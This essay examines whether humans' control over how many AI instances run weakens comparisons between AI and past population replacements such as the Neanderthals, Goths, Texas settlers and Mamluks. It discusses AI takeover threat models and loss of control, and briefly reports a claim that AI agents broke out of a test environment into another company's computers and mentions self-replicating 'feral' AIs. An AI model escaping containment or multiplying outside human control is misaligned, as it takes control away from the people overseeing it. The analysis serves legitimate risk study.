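# Does human control over how fast AI multiplies break the comparison with past population replacements?

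## How replacement models work and how they came to be applied to AI

A replacement model is a set of equations in which two populations compete and one can drive the other to extinction. Ecologists devised the basic version about a century ago for animals that live off the same resource. Archaeologists later used it to study how modern humans displaced the Neanderthals. Some writers on AI risk now apply the same pattern to people and AI systems, with people in the Neanderthals' place. A standard objection is that people, unlike the Neanderthals, control how many competitors they face, because they train the AI models, pay for the chips that run them and choose which ones to deploy.

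Judging that objection requires knowing which numbers are in the equations and which of them determine which population survives. The popular summary that the faster breeder wins is only partly right.

### The competition equations

Vito Volterra, Alfred Lotka and Georgy Gause laid the foundations between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s, according to *Resource competition and technological diversity*. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, start from the same equations. With K for carrying capacity, they read:

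dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + b₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + b₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ is the number of incumbents, N₂ is the number of newcomers, and the left-hand side is how fast each number changes. The growth rate, r, is how fast a population increases (births minus deaths) when nothing limits it. The carrying capacity, K, is the largest population that the available resources can sustain. The competition coefficient, b₁₂, measures how much one newcomer reduces the room left for incumbents. If it equals 0.5, two newcomers take up as much of the incumbents' room as one more incumbent would.

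The bracket is the fraction of room still free. While both populations are small, it stays near 1 and each population grows at nearly its full rate. The incumbents stop growing when their own number plus the share of their room the newcomers take up equals K₁, and they shrink when the total exceeds it.

To find out who survives, suppose the newcomers have filled their own capacity, K₂, and only a few incumbents remain. Those few can recover only if the newcomers leave them some room, meaning b₁₂K₂ is smaller than K₁. If it is larger, the incumbents die out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which one competitor disappears because the other occupies what it needs. The same test with the roles swapped shows whether a few newcomers can increase among established incumbents. Together the two tests give four cases.

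| b₁₂ compared with K₁/K₂ | b₂₁ compared with K₂/K₁ | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| larger | smaller | The newcomers exclude the incumbents |
| smaller | larger | The incumbents keep the newcomers out |
| smaller | smaller | Both survive |
| larger | larger | One excludes the other; the starting position decides which |

In an invented example, the incumbents' capacity is 100, the newcomers' is 200, b₁₂ is 0.8 and b₂₁ is 0.4. At full capacity, the newcomers take up room for 160 incumbents. There is only room for 100, so the incumbents die out. If b₁₂ is 0.3 instead, the newcomers take up room for only 60, and both populations survive, at about 45 incumbents and 182 newcomers. The incumbents still lose more than half their number, so coexistence in these equations can be a poor result for them.

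*Synthetic Ecosystems* says that for two populations with the same carrying capacity to coexist, members of each must compete more strongly with their own kind than with the other. It adds that one population may not drive out the other where competitors spread only locally, because the equations assume that everyone competes with everyone else at once.

Neither growth rate appears in the table. The growth rate, r, determines how quickly the outcome arrives. It can affect who wins only in the last row, where the early course of the competition matters. A newcomer that breeds more slowly than the incumbent can still replace it if the newcomer's carrying capacity is large enough and their needs overlap enough.

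### Why small advantages look decisive

The stronger claim, that any advantage in growth eliminates the slower-growing population, comes from a well-known paper by the biologist Hardin (1960), *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*. Hardin summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He explained that if two populations do not interbreed, live in the same place and occupy the same niche, the one that multiplies slightly faster will eventually displace the other completely.

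He illustrates this with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his balance. If this repeats for long enough, the second depositor owns everything.

The time this takes follows from compound growth. If the newcomers' growth rate exceeds the incumbents' by a fixed amount s per year, the ratio of newcomers to incumbents multiplies by eˢ every year. For the newcomers to go from 1% of the total to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99², or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the takeover lasts about 9.19/s years. That is about 920 years with an advantage of 1% a year, and about 92 with 10%. The bank's second depositor, starting with 1% of the money, would need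 roughly 94,000 years to reach 99%.

Small advantages look decisive in retrospect because 920 years is a short time to an archaeologist, and a difference of one percentage point in growth would be very hard to detect in bones and stone tools.

But the calculation assumes that the advantage keeps operating at full strength, and in the competition equations it does not. If two populations have the same carrying capacity and both competition coefficients equal 1, they are perfect substitutes. As they fill the available room, both brackets fall to zero and the ratio between the populations stops changing, however different their growth rates are. In Hardin's bank, the repeated confiscations prevent this because each one reopens room for another round of growth. Outside the bank, the faster-growing population keeps gaining on the other only if something else keeps freeing room.

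Hardin also acknowledged that observation alone could not refute the principle, because if two species coexist, ecologists conclude that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. He cited the experiments of Thomas Park, who for more than a decade put two species of flour beetle into closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same one. Hardin thought it was unclear how to interpret this result. Competition of the kind in the table's last row would produce that pattern, which is a reason to trust the principle more to predict whether one side will lose than to predict which side.

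### A model of the Neanderthals' disappearance

Modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago. Within some 5,000 years the Neanderthals, who had lived there for hundreds of thousands of years, were gone, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). The article describes a model by William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki. They modified the competition equations so that each species' carrying capacity depends on its "culture level", which can be thought of as the size or quality of its toolkit. Larger populations produce more innovations, and better tools support larger populations. A species on its own can therefore settle into either of two stable states, small with simple tools or large with advanced ones. In the model, a small band of modern humans with a higher culture level can push out a larger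 Neanderthal population, even if the two species are equally intelligent.

Wakano and colleagues, a team made up of the same three researchers and two others, add geography to the model. In their main simulations the two species have the same learning ability, competition coefficients and growth rate, so any advantage comes from where they start. Modern humans start at the high carrying capacity of 50 and Neanderthals at the low one of 20. Under the exclusion test from the table, modern humans can then replace Neanderthals only if the competition coefficient is above 20/50, or 0.4. In the simulations they do so at 0.5, while at 0.1 the Neanderthals survive as a minority, which the researchers expect interbreeding would absorb. Both results also require that modern humans can sustain their high capacity without too many skilled toolmakers. The researchers concede that starting all modern humans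 high and all Neanderthals low "may be special pleading", but they report that less extreme starting points can lead to the same outcome.

So modern humans win in this model even though both species have the same growth rate, which stays at 1 throughout. The modellers set that rate and nobody inside the model can change it, so the Neanderthals cannot lower the newcomers' birth rate.

Researchers still disagree about whether the Neanderthals really disappeared this way. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that the two species exploited similar niches, as the competition account requires. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, built two models without any competition and found that inbreeding, chance and the difficulties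 very small groups have in reproducing might have been enough. In another model, described in Popular Archaeology's *Declining fertility rates may explain Neanderthal extinction, suggests new model*, a 2.7% fall in the fertility of young Neanderthal women leads to extinction within 10,000 years, and an 8% fall within 4,000. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* calls direct confrontation between the species unsubstantiated, but allows that the mere presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. The competition models establish that rivalry could have removed the Neanderthals, but they are much weaker evidence that it did.

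### From Neanderthals to AI

The equations were used outside biology well before they were applied to AI. *Resource competition and technological diversity* uses them to model one technology replacing another, and *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* fits an adapted version to three archaeological cases of the spread of farming. In the AI version, the incumbents are people and the newcomers are AI systems.

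In online debates about AI risk, people usually raise the Neanderthal comparison in response to those who doubt that AI systems would have much reason to attack people. The doubters argue that violence is wasteful, that trade would benefit AI systems more, and that many separate AIs would not act as one. The reply is that the same was true of modern humans, who had no common leader, fought one another and could have traded with the Neanderthals, yet the Neanderthals still died out. AI systems might likewise come to outnumber people, multiply faster and need the same land and energy. The doubters answer that one such case shows what can happen when a more capable population arrives, but is weak evidence of what happens by default. On the evidence above they have a point, since there are several competing explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction.

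A more general version comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and predicts that AIs will surpass people in both capability and fitness, in many cases by a wide margin. Part of his case concerns ability: processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, and AIs can pool their work in larger groups than people can manage. The part closest to the population models concerns copying. An AI could duplicate itself perfectly and without limit, whereas people need nine months and then around 20 years of upbringing to produce an adult who shares half of each parent's genome. (Hendrycks goes on to argue that selection will favour selfish AIs, which is a claim about how AIs change over time and not about how many there are.)

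Fast copying is a reason to expect a high r, but a high r alone does not produce exclusion. Exclusion depends on the other two quantities, which are how many AI systems the world's resources could sustain and how much of what people need each system would use up. Copying speed determines neither, though it would shorten the time available to respond if the other conditions held.

### What counts as an individual, a birth and a death

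Applying the equations to AI also requires deciding what to count. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) matches each term in the equations to a counterpart in AI. The individual becomes an instance, which usually means one running copy of an AI model, but the paper defines it more strictly as the fixed amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) needed to run one copy of a reference model. A bigger model counts as several instances, so a company that replaces one large model with ten small ones on the same chips has not enlarged the AI population.

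A lineage is a family of AI models and copies that share either a training recipe or weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026. If those agents all shared one model's weights, they were thousands of individuals from a single lineage.

An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, estimated at three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. The rule behind the 920-year figure also applies here, with cycles in place of years. A lineage whose growth rate exceeds a rival's by 10% per cycle needs about 92 cycles to go from 1% of their combined number to 99%. With three-month cycles, that takes 23 years. This example models competition between two AI lineages, so it doesn't directly apply to people.

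The competition coefficient, which measures how much each newcomer harms the incumbents, is unknown for AI's effect on people. In the competition equations it is always positive, so every additional newcomer leaves the incumbents worse off. Lo and Zhao do not assume this about AI. Their model adds a contribution from AI activity to the human population's own growth rate, and that contribution is positive if enough AI instances spend resources on services to people and negative if too few do. Applying the Neanderthal pattern to AI unchanged therefore assumes that AI, on balance, takes more from people than it gives them.

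An instance is born when it starts running and dies when it is shut down or retired. The removal rate is the share of instances that die in a given period. Lo and Zhao combine births and deaths into a single figure, the number of instances that each one carries into the next cycle. Their instances earn revenue and attention, which finance further instances, so a lineage that earns more can grow faster. A copy of the weights on a disk counts as an individual only while a person or program gives it compute. In the AI case, the running total of compute allocations takes the place of the constant r in the Neanderthal models.

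## The argument that humans set the rate at which AI multiplies

The objection to the Neanderthal comparison is that people control how many AIs exist by deciding how much compute AI models get, whereas Neanderthals had no such control over the number of modern humans.

Critics of takeover analogies usually make this argument in a sentence or two, but it needs five premises to reach a conclusion about replacement. The list is a reconstruction of several writers' arguments, and none of these writers defends all five.

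1. The incumbents who lost past replacements did not set the newcomers' rate of increase.
2. People do set the rate at which AI systems increase.
3. Whoever sets a newcomer's rate of increase can prevent it from replacing the incumbent.
4. People will use that power in time.
5. People will keep that power for as long as they need it.

### Who asserts which premise

A commenter on *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the claim about past losers, calling the analogy a false equivalency because "Animals did not create human beings". Someone replied that people will not create the AIs that disempower them either, in the relevant sense of "create", and contrasted such AIs with ordinary software. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a similar contrast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed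 in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. They say engineers found a training process that grows an intelligent machine, without working out how to craft one and without anybody having to understand what goes on inside it.

That reply is about how well people understand what they make. The objection requires only that people decide how much of it to make. Brewers decided how many vats to fill for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was.

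"Create" is a poor word for the objection. Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, treats "we made it in our image, so we control it" as a fallacy. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of the gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally produced the line that led to humans. That gave gorillas no say over how many humans there would be. Premise 1 is safer as a claim about numbers than as a claim about origins. In that form, it holds for gorillas and, as far as anyone knows, for Neanderthals.

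In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich assert premise 2, that the "reproduction" of AI is fully under human control, because people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself. Control of reproduction is also the usual test of whether a species counts as domesticated, and in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that today's AI systems have lived under "total domestication" for their entire existence. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes AI products made of dozens of models that start up on demand, perform a short task and form no lasting whole, which would mean that each instance exists because somebody asked for something.

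Boudry and Friederich are talking about models and releases, which a handful of companies decide on, while Drexler is talking about running copies. A company that releases a model leaves much of the decision about how many copies to run to its customers. Humans make both kinds of decision, but nobody decides the total number of running copies.

None of these writers quite asserts premise 3, that setting the rate is enough to prevent replacement. Boudry and Friederich come closest when they say that AI systems will remain domesticated only if people always control their reproduction. But they distinguish domestication from safety. An army that bred AI systems for lethality would fully control their reproduction, and the systems would still be dangerous. Their dispute with Hendrycks is also about whether selection will make AIs selfish. They do not try to show that people who control the number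 of AI systems cannot lose out to them, so anyone who uses their argument to show this has to add premise 3.

In the same paper, Boudry and Friederich offer evidence from other industries that people will use their power in time. Competition did not make flying more dangerous, because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to early critics' predictions. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. Their examples also concern only the safety of each unit. Airlines made each flight safer while running many more flights. An industry can meet every demand for a safer product without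 ever limiting how much of it there is, and premise 4 requires that somebody set that limit.

Some people close to the technology doubt that humans will limit how fast AI multiplies. In a discussion on Understanding AI, one participant recommended keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, but conceded that people might collectively lack the foresight and discipline to do it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI developers, including senior staff at all the major Western ones, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Their request suggests that they do not expect the companies to slow down without help, though it also shows that many of them would like to slow down.

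Lee's review contains the best case for premise 5, that people will keep the power. A small difference in skill can decide a chess game because both players start with equal resources. But governments and companies already hold the essential resources and will not want to give them up, and an AI that turned against them would start with almost nothing. People could also run other copies of the leading models and ask them for advice, so the contest, according to Understanding AI, would be between the best AI and people advised by the second-best.

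Boudry also suggests that AI would not contest human control. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would sit and wait for input. If Kaplan is right, AI systems will never try to take over their own copying, and people can lose control only by giving it away. But Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he expects that people will need domesticated AIs to hunt down feral ones, meaning AIs that reproduce outside human control. This is a weaker version of premise 5, in which people lose control of some AI systems but keep control of enough others to recover. One of his readers replied that AI agents had already broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers.

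Other critics reject the takeover analogies without using any of the five premises. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans was a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again. Another participant in the Understanding AI discussion objected to the comparison with Europeans in North America, arguing that the Europeans won because of imported weapons and diseases, not because they were inherently cleverer. Such objections could succeed even if people had no control over AI's numbers.

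### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from the fact that humans decide how many AI systems there are. The weaker one is that replacement is not inevitable, so the Neanderthal model does not apply to AI without changes. The stronger one is that replacement will not happen.

Part of the weak conclusion follows from premise 2 alone. If people choose how many AI systems to run, a modeller cannot keep the constant growth rate of the competition equations and has to describe how people choose. To conclude also that replacement is not inevitable, a critic needs a mild version of premise 3, which is that at least one choice open to people would prevent replacement. The critic does not need to predict what people will choose.

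For the same reason, the weak conclusion offers little comfort. An incumbent population that doesn't prevent its replacement is still replaced, even if it could have prevented it.

The strong conclusion depends on all of premises 2 to 5. Premise 5 is especially demanding because it has no end date. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 1% chance each year of losing control for good. They would then have a 37% chance of still holding it after a century. To raise that to about 90%, they would have to cut the yearly risk to 0.1%. A critic could claim only that replacement is unlikely, but that still requires people to be likely to use their control and likely to keep it.

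The strong conclusion does not need premise 1. If people today control AI's numbers, can prevent replacement that way, will do so and will go on doing so, then it makes no difference what the Neanderthals could do. Premise 1 keeps history out of the argument. If no past loser ever controlled the newcomers' numbers, past losses provide no evidence about how well such control works. If some did control them, their experience is evidence about premises 3, 4 and 5.

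### Setting a rate, vetoing it and contributing to it

Before looking at that record, it helps to be exact about "control". Let N be the number of newcomers and A the number that the incumbent lets in, or switches on, each year. Let g be the yearly rate at which the newcomers add to their own number without asking anyone, and m the removal rate. Leaving aside any limit on resources,

dN/dt = A + gN − mN

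The term A is permitted growth, which for AI means new instances or models that a person or organisation decided to create. The term gN is self-sustained growth, which for AI means instances that AI systems create and pay for without human permission. If every new instance needs a human decision, g is zero.

Suppose an incumbent admits 1,000 newcomers a year and removes 20% of those present each year (m = 20%). If the newcomers don't multiply by themselves (g = 0), their population levels off at 5,000, where removals equal admissions. If they also multiply by 25% a year (g = 25%), growth exceeds removals, and the population keeps growing even if the incumbent cuts admissions to zero. Ending admissions shrinks the population only if g is smaller than m.

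An incumbent fully sets the rate if it chooses A and m while g stays at zero. A veto gives it less control, because somebody else proposes each increase and the incumbent can only accept or refuse, as when an emperor answers a petition or a regulator rules on a model that a company wants to release. A veto can keep numbers down, but the incumbent has to notice each proposal and enforce each refusal. Contributing to the rate gives even less control. For example, a chatbot subscriber's requests start a few instances a day, and the total hardly changes if she cancels.

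"People control how many AI systems there are" is true on all three readings, but only the first two imply that anyone can stop the growth.

The argument also depends on how control is divided. Suppose ten developers can each expand the AI population without the others' consent. Growth then stops only if all ten stop. If each would hold back with 90% probability, independently of the others, all ten would hold back only 35% of the time. If expansion instead needs the agreement of all ten, because each supplies a part that the others cannot replace, one cautious supplier can stop it. The word "people" in premise 2 leaves open whether each person can start growth alone or can stop it alone.

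### Newcomers whom the incumbent let in

Premise 1 looks less secure when the examples extend beyond the Neanderthals, because writers on AI risk also cite newcomers who were invited. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with the Manchus. In 1644, after rebels had captured Beijing, the Ming general Wu Sangui opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces in return for their help against the rebels. The Manchus helped him defeat the rebels and then took the throne. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used an older example at Davos in 2026, in a session recorded in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). According to TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he retold the myth of Vortigern, a British king who imported Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies.

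A myth is weak evidence, and the Manchus were already a powerful neighbour. Four other cases show more clearly what an incumbent decided and what followed: the Goths in the Roman Empire, American settlers in Texas, the Mamluks in Egypt and the Dutch in Japan. No people died out in any of these cases, so they cannot show how an extinction happens. They bear on an earlier step, whether an incumbent who decides how many newcomers there will be stays in charge. They also cannot give a failure rate, because they were chosen for their clarity and incumbents who quietly kept newcomers in check have left fewer dramatic stories.

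### Rome and the Goths, 376

In 376, large groups of Goths fleeing the Huns gathered on the north bank of the Danube and asked the emperor Valens to let them into the Roman Empire. The fullest account is in *Res Gestae* (English translation, 1935) by Ammianus Marcellinus, a former Roman soldier. The Goths promised to live peacefully and to supply auxiliary troops if Rome needed them. Valens's court was delighted, because it expected the newcomers to strengthen the army and let the provinces pay gold into the treasury in place of the recruits they owed each year.

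Valens had the power to refuse entry, and he admitted the Theruingi but turned away the Greuthungi. Roman officials then ferried the Theruingi across the Danube for several days and nights in boats, on rafts and in hollowed tree trunks. Ammianus Marcellinus writes that the officials tried to count them and gave up. Modern estimates of the total who eventually crossed range from about 90,000 to 200,000, the figure another ancient writer reported.

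The emperor then depended on subordinates to carry out his decision. Rome required the Goths to hand over their weapons, but negligent officials often let them stay armed. Two generals, Lupicinus and Maximus, left the newcomers short of food and sold them dogs to eat, taking one person as a slave for each dog. As anger grew, Lupicinus sent soldiers to hurry the Theruingi inland. That left the river unpatrolled, and the Greuthungi, whom Valens had refused entry, crossed in makeshift boats. Rome did not have enough men to manage the Theruingi and keep out the Greuthungi at the same time.

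The Theruingi marched slowly so that the Greuthungi could join them. At Marcianople, Lupicinus invited two Gothic leaders to dinner and killed their attendants. The Theruingi revolted and destroyed most of his army. On 9 August 378, at Adrianople, the Goths and their allies killed Valens and about two-thirds of the force he had brought. Under a treaty of October 382, Rome gave them land inside the empire, where they lived under their own authority.

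It is debatable how free Valens's choice was. Most of his army was in the east, facing Persia, and the troops in the Balkans might not have been able to hold the river even if he had refused the Goths entry. An incumbent that cannot safely refuse entry has barely any control. Ammianus Marcellinus blames the generals' greed and describes the Goths as blameless when the abuses began. If he is right, the number admitted mattered less than how Rome treated them, and a better count at the riverbank would not have saved Valens, though the eastern empire lasted another thousand years.

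### Mexico and the American settlers in Texas

Texas comes closest of the four to a replacement, because the newcomers became most of the population. In January 1821, when Texas had a few thousand Mexican inhabitants, the Spanish authorities gave Moses Austin, an American businessman, permission to bring in 300 families. He died that summer, and his son Stephen carried out the plan under newly independent Mexico.

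Mexico formalized the arrangement in a national law of August 1824, which left most of the terms to the states. The state of Coahuila and Texas passed its own law in March 1825. Under the state law, an agent called an *empresario* contracted to settle a set number of families in a set area within six years, and received land as payment. The settlers got land cheaply and were supposed to become Mexican citizens and Catholics.

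On paper, this came close to setting a rate, because every contract specified a number, a place and a deadline. In practice, control was divided among the national government, which worried about the border, the state, which wanted settlers, and the agents, who earned more land the more families they brought. Americans could also cross without a contract. Smithsonian magazine's *When Mexico's Immigration Troubles Came From Americans Crossing the Border* recounts that Mexican officials became alarmed about illegal immigration from the United States soon after independence. General Manuel de Mier y Terán, whom the government sent to inspect the region, wrote from the eastern town of Nacogdoches in 1828 that foreigners there outnumbered Mexicans ten to one.

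The government responded with the law of 6 April 1830. Article 11 barred further settlement by people from neighbouring countries, which in Texas meant Americans, and suspended the contracts that agents had not yet fulfilled. The law also banned bringing in more slaves and promoted settlement by Mexicans, but few came. A few small garrisons had to enforce it along a long border, and the government made exceptions for the colonies of Austin and another agent, Green DeWitt.

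Americans kept arriving despite the ban, and Mexico's Congress repealed it with effect from May 1834. Texas had roughly 7,000 American settlers in 1830. When Colonel Juan Almonte inspected the territory in 1834, he put its settled population at about 21,000, of whom only about 4,000 lived in the mainly Mexican district around San Antonio. The settlers and their Mexican allies declared independence on 2 March 1836 and defeated the Mexican army at San Jacinto on 21 April. The United States annexed Texas in 1845.

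In the equation's terms, Mexico tried to cut A in 1830, when g was already large. The settlers were having children, and relatives and strangers were following them without permission. Mexico had no practical way to remove people faster than their numbers grew. The settlers also resented the ban, and the new garrisons and customs posts led to armed clashes in 1832. Using the control late did harm as well as failing, which counts against any version of premise 4 that omits "in time".

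### Egypt and the Mamluks, 1250

The rulers of Egypt had far tighter control over numbers than Rome or Mexico, and they lost power anyway. The Ayyubid sultans, from the dynasty Saladin founded, bought boys on the slave markets, most of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The sultans converted the boys to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry, then freed them and gave them income from land. These soldiers were called Mamluks, which means "owned". Their sons were free-born Muslims and by custom did not join the corps, so it could maintain its numbers only by buying more boys. The corps therefore had almost no self-sustained growth, and its buyers controlled how fast it grew.

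Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who distrusted his relatives, bought between 800 and 1,000 such soldiers in the 1240s and housed them on an island in the Nile at Cairo. In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died that November with the war undecided. His Mamluks did much to defeat the French early in 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to claim the throne, promoted his own followers and threatened the senior Mamluks, who murdered him on 2 May 1250. Al-Salih's widow reigned briefly, and the Mamluk commander Aybak became sultan that summer. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

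Participants in online debates about AI risk have noticed the parallel between the Mamluks and machines that people train to serve them. The small number of Mamluks matters most for the argument about growth rates. About a thousand of them took over a country of several million. Even if the sultan had bought only enough Mamluks for a useful guard, that limit would not have protected his son. The sultan had given them control of the best troops in the country when he could not do without them. Premise 3, that whoever sets the newcomers' rate can prevent them from taking over, fails here even though premise 2 holds almost perfectly.

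After the coup, Mamluk numbers still depended on someone choosing to buy more recruits, but Mamluk sultans and commanders now did the buying and training. The Egyptian population went on much as before under its new rulers, so the case is evidence about losing power but not direct evidence about dying out.

### Japan and the Dutch on Dejima

For more than two centuries, Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, kept a group of foreign newcomers as small as it wanted. In the 1630s it ordered Nagasaki merchants to build an artificial island, Dejima, in the harbour to hold the Portuguese traders. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and moved the Dutch East India Company's trading post to Dejima in 1641. The island measured about 120 metres by 75 and had one guarded bridge to the town.

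Fewer than twenty Dutchmen usually lived on Dejima. They could not bring wives or leave without permission, and for most of the period the Dutch East India Company had to replace the head of the post every year. The shogunate allowed two Dutch ships a year from 1715 and only one from 1790. It controlled who entered and who left, and the community could not grow by itself. It also enforced its refusals. When a Portuguese delegation came from Macau in 1640 to ask for trade to resume, the authorities executed 61 of its members and sent the rest home to report what had happened.

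Japan had not always managed this. In the sixteenth century, rival lords competed for Portuguese trade and guns, and in 1580 one of them gave Nagasaki to the Jesuits. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then uniting the country, ordered the missionaries out in 1587, but for years hardly anyone enforced the order. By the early seventeenth century there were perhaps 300,000 Japanese Christians. Tight control came only after the Tokugawa ended the rivalry between the lords, so that no lord could gain by admitting foreigners whom a neighbour had turned away.

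The shogunate had other advantages that Valens and al-Salih lacked. The Dutch were few and a long way from home. They brought useful goods and news of the outside world, but the government did not depend on them for defense and could have closed their post without endangering itself. But the restrictions slowed Japan's adoption of foreign technology. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports, and in March 1854 the shogunate signed a treaty. The Dutch had never broken out of Dejima, but controlling them did not protect Japan from a stronger power that had developed elsewhere. A country that limits its own AI systems would be similarly exposed to systems that other countries build.

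## What people decide today about training, copying and compute

AI's growth rate results from separate decisions, made by different people, to train models, run copies of them, buy chips and retire old versions. Premise 2, that people set the rate at which AI systems increase, is more accurate for some of these decisions than for others.

| Decision | Who makes it | How soon it takes effect | What outsiders can see |
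| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a training run | The developer's executives | Months to get a usable model, minutes to stop a run | Little before release |
| Choosing how many instances to run | Customers, employees and scheduling software, within the developer's limits | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Allocating chips, power and money | Chip makers, cloud companies, investors, governments and developers | Often years for a new data centre | A good deal |
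| Retiring or shutting down a model | The developer, if it has kept the weights to itself | Minutes, or months if customers get notice | Public models only |

### Starting a training run

A training run produces the weights that every later instance uses. It adds no instances by itself, but it determines how much compute each one needs and how much useful work it can do, which affects how many instances customers will pay for.

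Most organisations still cannot carry out the largest training runs. A run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors nearly five months at 40% of their rated speed. But 10,000 processors are a tiny fraction of the world's supply, and runs of this size are becoming common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

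A developer has almost complete control over a training run in progress. Engineers can halt it within minutes, and they often do so when hardware fails, then resume from a saved copy. Outsiders may not know the run exists. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. This requirement doesn't give the Commission a say in whether a run starts.

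### Choosing how many instances to run

Most new instances start when a customer sends a request and the developer's software finds chips to handle it, without an executive's approval. Developers influence how many instances run at once through prices, usage limits and the number of chips they set aside, but within those constraints the number rises and falls from second to second.

Companies rarely publish how many AI instances they run. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem in September 2026, but that single project gives little indication of the company's total. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's own researchers at the prices outside customers pay. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply that use by 4,096. OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold in 2025, from the equivalent of 386,000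 H100s to 1.7 million, by Epoch AI's estimate. The researchers' use therefore cannot keep doubling monthly for long, even if they take chips from other work.

An agent that receives a task from a person can also divide the work and launch other agents to help. This is still permitted growth, because the person authorised the job, pays for it and can end it. The person sets the spending limit, but software determines how many helpers run, and the person may have no idea of the number.

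The best public estimate of how many AI instances could run comes from Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. AI chip production depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, so they started with projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 and calculated how many top-end Nvidia processors those shipments would allow. They then multiplied that total by the number of agents each processor can run at once, counting one continuously running session as one agent.

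Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that this hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, that equals the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

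Choosing the model that needs less computation therefore multiplies the number of agents by between 11 and 58 without adding any chips. Under Lo and Zhao's stricter definition of an instance, the number would not increase. Whoever controls the chips controls how much computation takes place, but the number of running copies also depends on which models people choose.

All these figures describe what the hardware could support. Slow construction could delay when the chips come into use, and Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents. The estimates also vary widely with the method of counting. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers on the tasks AI could then do, but dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated processing power of a human brain gave only about 100,000.

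### Allocating chips, power and money

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023.

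Compute is the easiest of the four to control, mainly because few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory. Each of these steps is necessary, so if the companies at any one step refused to supply the next, they would slow everything after it.

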